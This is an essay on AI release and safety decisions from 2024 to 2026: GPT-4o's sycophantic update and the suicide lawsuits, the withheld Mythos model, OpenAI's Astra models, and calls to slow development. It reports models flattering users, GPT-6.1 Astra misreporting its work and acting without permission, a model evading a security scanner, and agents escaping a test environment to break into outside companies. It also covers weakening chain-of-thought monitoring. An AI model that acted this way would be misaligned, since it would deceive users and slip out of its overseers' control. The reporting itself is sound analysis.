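The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers with access to versions of the model from early March until late June. They had about two months before the launch, and some were still testing six weeks after it.

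In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short testing periods had become normal at OpenAI. Testers had days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a summary of the report in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved described less thorough work and too few resources, and attributed the hurry to competitors. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI referred the newsletter to its newly updated Preparedness Framework.

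A laboratory that has automated its tests can repeat in days what once took months, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. Automation helps much less with problems nobody has thought of yet. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes a person familiar with GPT-4's testing who said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the tests.

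### The update that flattered users

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release, and an update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

When OpenAI updates a model, it rewards answers according to several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

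An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.66 to 0.50. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60, and training produces more flattery even though nobody decided to reward it.

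OpenAI then put the updated model through its usual checks:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sets of questions | Generally good | None of them measured flattery |
| Safety tests | No reason to stop | They mostly covered malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | People often like being agreed with |
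| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named flattery as the problem |

The company gave more weight to good test results than to a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A larger user trial would probably have made the mistake worse by producing even firmer evidence that people liked the model.

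OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, so the company can't fairly say that the risk was unknown. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

The update went out on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see from users' reactions that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a large number of people may have used the flattering version.

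The GPT-4o case is a fairly good example of learning from release. OpenAI had kept the old version, so it could undo the change for everyone. It added tests for flattery and promised that bad behaviour could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier, though people were already using the chatbot for makeshift therapy by early 2023.

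### The Raine family's lawsuit

The version OpenAI restored was still GPT-4o, and the first lawsuit over a suicide concerns a death before the April update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Bloomberg Government reported the case in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, validated his despair and gave him information that helped him end his life. They say his daily use grew from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March.

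The Raines claim that Altman rushed GPT-4o's launch, bringing it forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present a new model the next day, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test. If a court accepts this, it will be clear evidence of the competitive pressure that also hurried Google's Bard. But the week of tests that the Washington Post reported was for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and another month of those tests would not have shown how GPT-4o spoke to an unhappy teenager.

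The more important allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's answers about self-harm with single questions. The Raines infer this from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o scored 100% on those questions, but they say its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with conversations of several turns. Some of the fall may come from harder questions, because OpenAI builds its newer tests around cases its models handle badly. For the same reason, the lower score doesn't mean that a quarter of real conversations went wrong.

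OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Microsoft had found the same problem in Bing's chatbot 15 months before GPT-4o came out.

In their complaint, the Raines also object to a change in OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. The 2022 guidelines required it to refuse requests for content that promoted self-harm. Under the Model Spec of May 2024, it was supposed to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines think OpenAI wanted to keep users talking. There is a reasonable case for the new rule, because a flat refusal can leave someone alone in a crisis, but that case is much weaker if OpenAI knows that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

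OpenAI denied responsibility in court. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, it attributed the harm, to the extent that anything had caused it, to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It also pointed out that its terms forbade asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company offered the family its sympathy and said the complaint used selected parts of chats that needed more context, including "difficult facts about Adam's mental health". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

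The claim that the harm was unforeseeable is the hardest part of this defence to believe. OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide, so it must have expected some users to ask them.

### Where the cases stand

More families sued, as did people who say ChatGPT fed their delusions. In February 2026, California's courts brought twelve of the cases together, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes. By 1 December, a single San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, had 33 cases before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

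If courts treat ChatGPT as a product, families can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from this stricter standard. National Law Review notes that another court has treated a chatbot made by Character.AI as a product.

A related case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to halt his estate's suit while a state court considers the mother's death, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

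Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits share long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, using flattery to build dependence, and rushing out new models with too little testing. The first charge may be the easiest to prove, because it depends on what OpenAI told customers and a state would not have to show what caused any particular death.

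### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often its users show signs of a crisis, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, which gives these totals:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
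| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are large, but they don't establish that ChatGPT caused harm. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service of this size will have many users who have such thoughts. Some of them turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell.

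Death statistics don't settle the matter either. Roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of those 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide in a year without any influence from a chatbot. If ChatGPT raised that number by 1%, or lowered it by 1% by persuading people to get help, the difference would be about 700 lives a year, which national statistics would be unlikely to reveal.

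Experiments have so far answered narrower questions. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tested how ChatGPT and two rival chatbots answered questions about suicide. The chatbots generally declined the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones, Fortune (2025) reported on the day the Raines sued. The study assessed the quality of the answers but did not measure their effect on users.

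A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed almost 1,000 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The Raines' complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so the chatbot did not create his distress. It may still have made the outcome worse, which his parents have to prove. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, says that Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, had no history of mental health problems. The group also represents two adults who it says developed psychosis through months of conversation with ChatGPT and are now recovering. Lawyers choose such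 cases because they are striking, and nobody can know how these people would have fared without a chatbot.

On present evidence, a model that agrees too readily probably makes some existing mental health crises worse. A person with a delusion needs someone to doubt it, and GPT-4o tended to agree. It is much less certain whether chatbots cause crises in people who were previously well, or how often. Whether they prevent some crises is just as poorly studied.

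### Taking GPT-4o away

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without notice. Users protested immediately. Some had built their work around the old model, especially in creative writing, and found the new one curt. Others described losing a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

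Less than three weeks later the Raines sued. In their amended complaint that autumn, they criticised OpenAI for not having withdrawn GPT-4o, while another group was demanding that the company keep it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and people again campaigned to keep it. The company said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people.

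Switching GPT-4o off was technically simple, as it had been with Tay, but the decision was difficult because the warmth people wanted to keep was closely related to the fault. The people most attached to the model were probably also among those it could harm most, and losing it abruptly might harm them too. Many others were adults who simply preferred one product to another, and their wishes deserve some weight. A company can make such a withdrawal easier on users by announcing an end date at release and giving proper notice, but it can't know at launch how fond of the model people will become.

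Complaints continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Mathias Habib's lawsuit alleges that he began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026. ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-4o by then, so he was presumably talking to one of its successors.

### What more testing could have found

OpenAI could have caught the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with an afternoon of testing. A tester states false beliefs or describes foolish plans and counts how often the model agrees. Researchers at Anthropic had published tests like this in 2023. OpenAI had enough time to run one, but it needed to decide beforehand that a bad result would stop the update.

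Longer tests, with simulated users like those Microsoft had used for Bing's chatbot, could also have shown that the safeguards weakened over long conversations. In October 2025, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance as new, and in February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* announced methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI could have run such tests before releasing GPT-4o. Experts who compared answers in high-risk conversations found 39 to 52% fewer bad ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), so the problem was at least partly fixable.

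Attachment and slowly growing delusions are harder to find, because a simulated user can't become lonely. If months of use caused a serious crisis in one person out of 10,000, a trial with 30,000 volunteers would probably include at least one such case. But OpenAI's estimate implies that about 21 people in a group that size would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, so a case caused by the model would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

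Finding an effect that rare takes millions of users and a comparison group. OpenAI could have given GPT-4o to half its users for six months, left the rest with the older model, and counted signs of distress in both groups. It published its first estimates 17 months after the launch, without such a comparison. Delaying the release would not have provided one, but releasing the model more slowly could have, provided that OpenAI started counting in the first week and was prepared to withdraw a model that many people liked.

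## Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, two models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to sell it. The company described the model as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic published 244 pages on the model's abilities and risks, the first such document it had written for a model that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI was guessing about misuse when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, whereas Anthropic had already seen Mythos find "zero-days", which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and turn them into working attacks without human help.

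Mythos's hacking ability came with skill at ordinary programming. On a standard test in which models repair faults in real programs, it scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's previous best model. A model that can find faults can help people repair or exploit them, so software maintainers had at least as much use for Mythos as criminals did.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic gave access to Mythos by invitation, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, the launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The partners could use the model only for defence, which mostly means finding and repairing flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

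Anthropic monitored the partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, according to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's documentation. The practical reason is that defenders often have to write code that exploits a flaw to find out whether it is serious, so blocking such code would also block much of the defensive work.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped its customers would eventually be able to use equally capable models safely. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards against hacking and questions on sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how far the company had moved from its initial judgment that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Organisations that already had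 Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, with some of Fable's safeguards lifted.

mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains how the safeguards worked in version 5.1, which went on sale in September. If a user asks Fable for something risky in cybersecurity or the life sciences, it either refuses or passes the request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are also a single model and came out on 9 November. By then organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos instead of waiting for an invitation.

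This arrangement is riskier than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In 2019 the public first received smaller models, and no trick could make them write as well as the full one. Fable's users have the full model behind filters, so anyone who defeats the filters gets some of what Anthropic withheld in April. Amazon's researchers did so within days of the June release, which led to the government order that took both models offline. But Anthropic can strengthen the filters, as it did before Fable returned in July.

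### OpenAI delays one Astra and drops the next

In August, OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and did more tests. The company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

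On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the rating, which it had never given to a model before. In one test, Astra built an attack that escaped from a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI nevertheless judged the model safe enough to release with stronger safeguards, and gave two main results as evidence:

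| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden hacking requests refused when testers used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests in which the model tried to attack nearby security systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

The first result is a big improvement, but a determined attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. With the older model, the chance would have been over 99%. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because similar jailbreaks tend to fail together and OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

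OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. It reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less reliably honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

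Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it stayed within its instructions. The improvement evidently didn't carry over to the next version, so a laboratory that tests one model thoroughly can't assume an update will behave as well. OpenAI had learned this in 2025, when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o after trusting good scores over its testers' unease. This time, researchers raised concerns during internal testing and the company acted on them.

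OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an upgrade.

### Caution, marketing or private advantage

People complained that warning about GPT-2's power also advertised it, and they could make the same complaint about Mythos. The companies behind Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra both had a reason to want such attention. Each was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The news about GPT-6.1 Astra also came at a convenient time. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, notes that AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day, when Altman was also due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference.

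The marketing explanation fits Mythos better than GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's warning was flattering because it implied that the model was too good at something. OpenAI had to admit that its new model misled users about its own work, which is unlikely to attract business customers. The Journal also broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, although Jain gave the newspaper an interview.

Even for Mythos, publicity can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, and the ability was real enough for OpenAI to treat a similar one in its own model as a reason for delay, even if Anthropic also used the danger for publicity.

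A more serious objection concerns the choice of partners. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not have the same tool. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic. All the launch partners that WaveSpeed names are based in the United States. Mythos was also much better than earlier models at general programming, so partners had something valuable that most of their rivals lacked, even if the terms limited its use to defence. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners received its most advanced hacking functions.

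But these were also sensible partners for a defensive programme. Apple, Google and Microsoft maintain software on billions of devices, and the Linux Foundation supports free software that much of the internet runs on, so a repair by any of them protects people who have never heard of Mythos. A small security firm that found a flaw in that software would still have to ask one of them to fix it. The arrangement becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because the partners make their most urgent repairs first but keep their commercial advantage for as long as others are excluded. Allowing outside organisations to apply is therefore an improvement, provided Anthropic judges a partner's competitors by the same standards.

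### Who checked the companies' reasons

Each company relied mainly on its own tests when it decided to hold a model back. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects outside researchers' responses to the GPT-6.1 decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules led by governments and thought talk of slowing down was beside the point. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it "peculiar" that anyone would debate withholding the model.

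Baronchelli added that the published information didn't show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. Jain named two kinds of fault, but an outsider would also need to know how often and in what tasks they occurred, and what score would have been good enough.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has provided some independent evidence about Mythos. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), most came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. This count doesn't show how often Mythos would do such things in normal use, and the version tested was later than the one Anthropic withheld in April. Still, the evidence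 supports the view that a model this good at hacking needs watching even when its user means well.

An unverified decision to withhold a model is less worrying than an unverified decision to release one. If OpenAI was too strict with GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost some sales and its customers lost some convenience, but if it was too lenient with GPT-6.2 Astra, other people could be harmed. The public had to trust the company's judgment in both cases. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem, and that companies need evidence of improvement beyond those tests. Such evidence matters most for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released.

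OpenAI described its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model passes through research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move, and can stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient. An internal safety group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release.

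This is a clear improvement on November 2022, when OpenAI's outside directors did not know that ChatGPT was coming. But the same organisation still sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The American government's voluntary review might not have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose reported faults were dishonesty and acting without permission, because the June executive order provides only for tests of hacking ability.

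### Use inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, argued that companies' private, internal development of AI is a serious threat to society. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face strengthened their argument. An OpenAI research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible, so no rule about public release could have prevented the break-in.

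Staff may also give a model more power than any customer could. According to 日本時事新聞, models in internal use at OpenAI can reach the internet, the company's messages, its source code and its computing systems. OpenAI says the risk changes in a major way when a model moves from an isolated research environment to this kind of use. During research, the company may run a model on a scale that few customers could afford. It had 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Research models also may not have finished their safety training, and they take far too many actions for people to check each one.

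A model's misbehaviour inside the company can be hard to spot even when the model openly describes it. OpenAI reported in July that the long-task model it had paused internally had taken a series of steps to get around a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although the model told its user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to an earlier stage. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it says that the model had to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it, and that it now monitors the activity of all its frontier models in research and internal use. On the day the GPT-6.1 news broke, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that no laboratory should continue a major training run without structured safety documents. These would be based on the "safety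 case", a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, which is already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain told reporters development had to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or in users' hands. Cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra addressed only safety in users' hands. Whether the model was also safe inside OpenAI depended on what staff could use it for, and outsiders were even less able to check that than to check a public product.

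### What a delay is worth to defenders

Withholding Mythos was useful mainly because it gave defenders time. It is hard to say how much, because Anthropic released the model's general abilities to the public in Fable after about two months, while ordinary users still don't have Mythos without the safeguards on its hacking ability. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI did not compare the two models, so it may have matched Mythos earlier with a model weaker than Astra.

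When a company delays a model's release, a rival that builds a comparable model doesn't end the delay if it is also careful. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking functions, so attackers still had to defeat its safeguards. In 2019, two students ended an earlier delay by OpenAI when they published a comparable model that anyone could download. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would end the current delay more completely, and the best open models are only some months behind the leaders.

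An example with invented numbers shows what defenders might do with the time. Suppose a model like Mythos can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, defenders who have it repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, and 30% of computers never install any given repair.

| Defenders' head start | Flaws nobody has repaired | Flaws left on the average computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
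| 2 months | 640 | 748 |
| 5 months | 328 | 530 |
| 12 months | 69 | 348 |

The last column adds the unrepaired flaws to 30% of the repaired ones. After five months, about two thirds of the flaws would have repairs, but the average computer would still have more than half of the flaws. After a year, about four fifths of the flaws left on the average computer would have repairs that its owner hadn't installed, and more time with the model would do little about those. Such computers could even become easier to attack, because a published repair shows where the flaw was.

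The first months are therefore the most useful, and more so if the partners can write fixes quickly and send them out automatically. A company such as Apple or Google can do that for many of its own devices, but a hospital with an old scanner may depend on a manufacturer that no longer supports it.

The defenders' work also helps less than the table suggests if the attackers' model finds different flaws. The number of flaws Glasswing's partners found would therefore be a weak measure of the programme's success. Better measures would be how many they repaired, how many computers received the repairs, and how often attackers later tried to use those flaws.

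Testing can contribute a little to defence. While OpenAI was testing how well Astra could attack V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages, the model found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting the flaws to V8's maintainers, who could then start fixing them before the model went on sale.

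## The calls to slow AI development in September 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had left their closed environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in to its systems days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

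Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. Until that summer, most demands for a slowdown had come from people outside the leading companies. In June, Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated way to pause when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In the two months after the break-in, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive and more than 1,000 employees spoke publicly about slowing down.

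### The employees' petition

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed. Willison noted that there were 1,324 signatures by early August.

The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than people could understand or control them. In this process, called "recursive self-improvement", each generation of AI does much of the work of building the next. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for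 pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

The cautious wording helped attract signatures. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or agreeing on how bad the danger was. He reprints a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. He adds that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

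Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories were "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing would close it, and would not begin their joint statement by saying how it might improve commutes.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The petition therefore suggests that people at every level of these companies were worried and did not think their employers could act alone, rather than that staff were rebelling against management. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

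### Pachocki's warning

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist published an essay. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that he was concerned "no one is prepared for the consequences" of machine intelligence continuing to rise so quickly. He did not believe any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to do the right thing by human standards, including in situations its training did not cover.)

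His reasons are technical. Developers mainly use two methods to align a model, and he thinks each has a weakness:

- They can reward good behaviour during training. This works well on average, but the model may not extend the lesson to new situations. In the July break-in the agents kept to one rule, against manipulating people, while breaking others in spirit.
- They can give the model training text that encourages good values. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to bend well-meaning thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal.

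Since neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies heavily on reading the model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without written reasoning.

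He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until laboratories shared a set of safety standards, and wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. OpenAI's own rules show why he might want outside enforcement. According to Nolan, OpenAI had promised to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it had better controls. It had just released GPT-6 Astra despite giving it that rating for hacking, and no outsider had to approve the decision.

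Pachocki also admitted that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think researchers should collectively make AI research go much faster. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) compares the essay with another OpenAI post from the same day, which reported that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by the company's research staff. A researcher in the middle of the range was using more than $600 of computing a day on these agents.

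### Coxon resigns

Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the industry. Coxon, who had signed the petition in July, accused OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which he had worked for, of "gambling with our lives". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes his estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

Coxon's date is a personal guess. His resignation makes his sincerity easier to believe, since he gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups, but it doesn't make the date more accurate. Pachocki and Coxon largely agreed about the danger, but Pachocki thought someone who took it seriously should stay at the frontier and help guide AI development, while Coxon had concluded that staying there added to the danger.

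### Amodei's argument

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere. The second was the July break-in, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". The break-in did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, and he wanted every leading developer to act as if the July break-in had happened to it.

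He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get continuing access to a company, much like its employees | Each company, or a government that requires it |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help |
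| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments agree on what they can verify | Governments, including China's |

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators, from groups such as METR, would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and study the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators working on site might learn what earlier versions of a model did during training, which a tester who receives the model shortly before release can't know.

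Evaluators also matter for the later steps because they could quickly inform companies of each other's restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh's model of a long race requires. As Amodei describes them, however, evaluators would observe and report, and a company could carry on despite a worrying report.

The second step could conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. An agreement to improve AI more slowly could look like this kind of deal. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would therefore need government support. The third step is even harder, because a government can hide a training run more easily than it can hide a missile.

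He stressed that pacing would not halt training. Companies would take the time they needed to make a model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done it.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 had made little sense. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" Models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could not study those behaviors in them. Current models can do both, and he called them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

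In terms of the earlier calculation of a delay's value, Amodei was arguing that researchers had become more likely to discover a danger during a delay. The July break-in somewhat supports this argument, since researchers could now study a real case of agents attacking outside companies.

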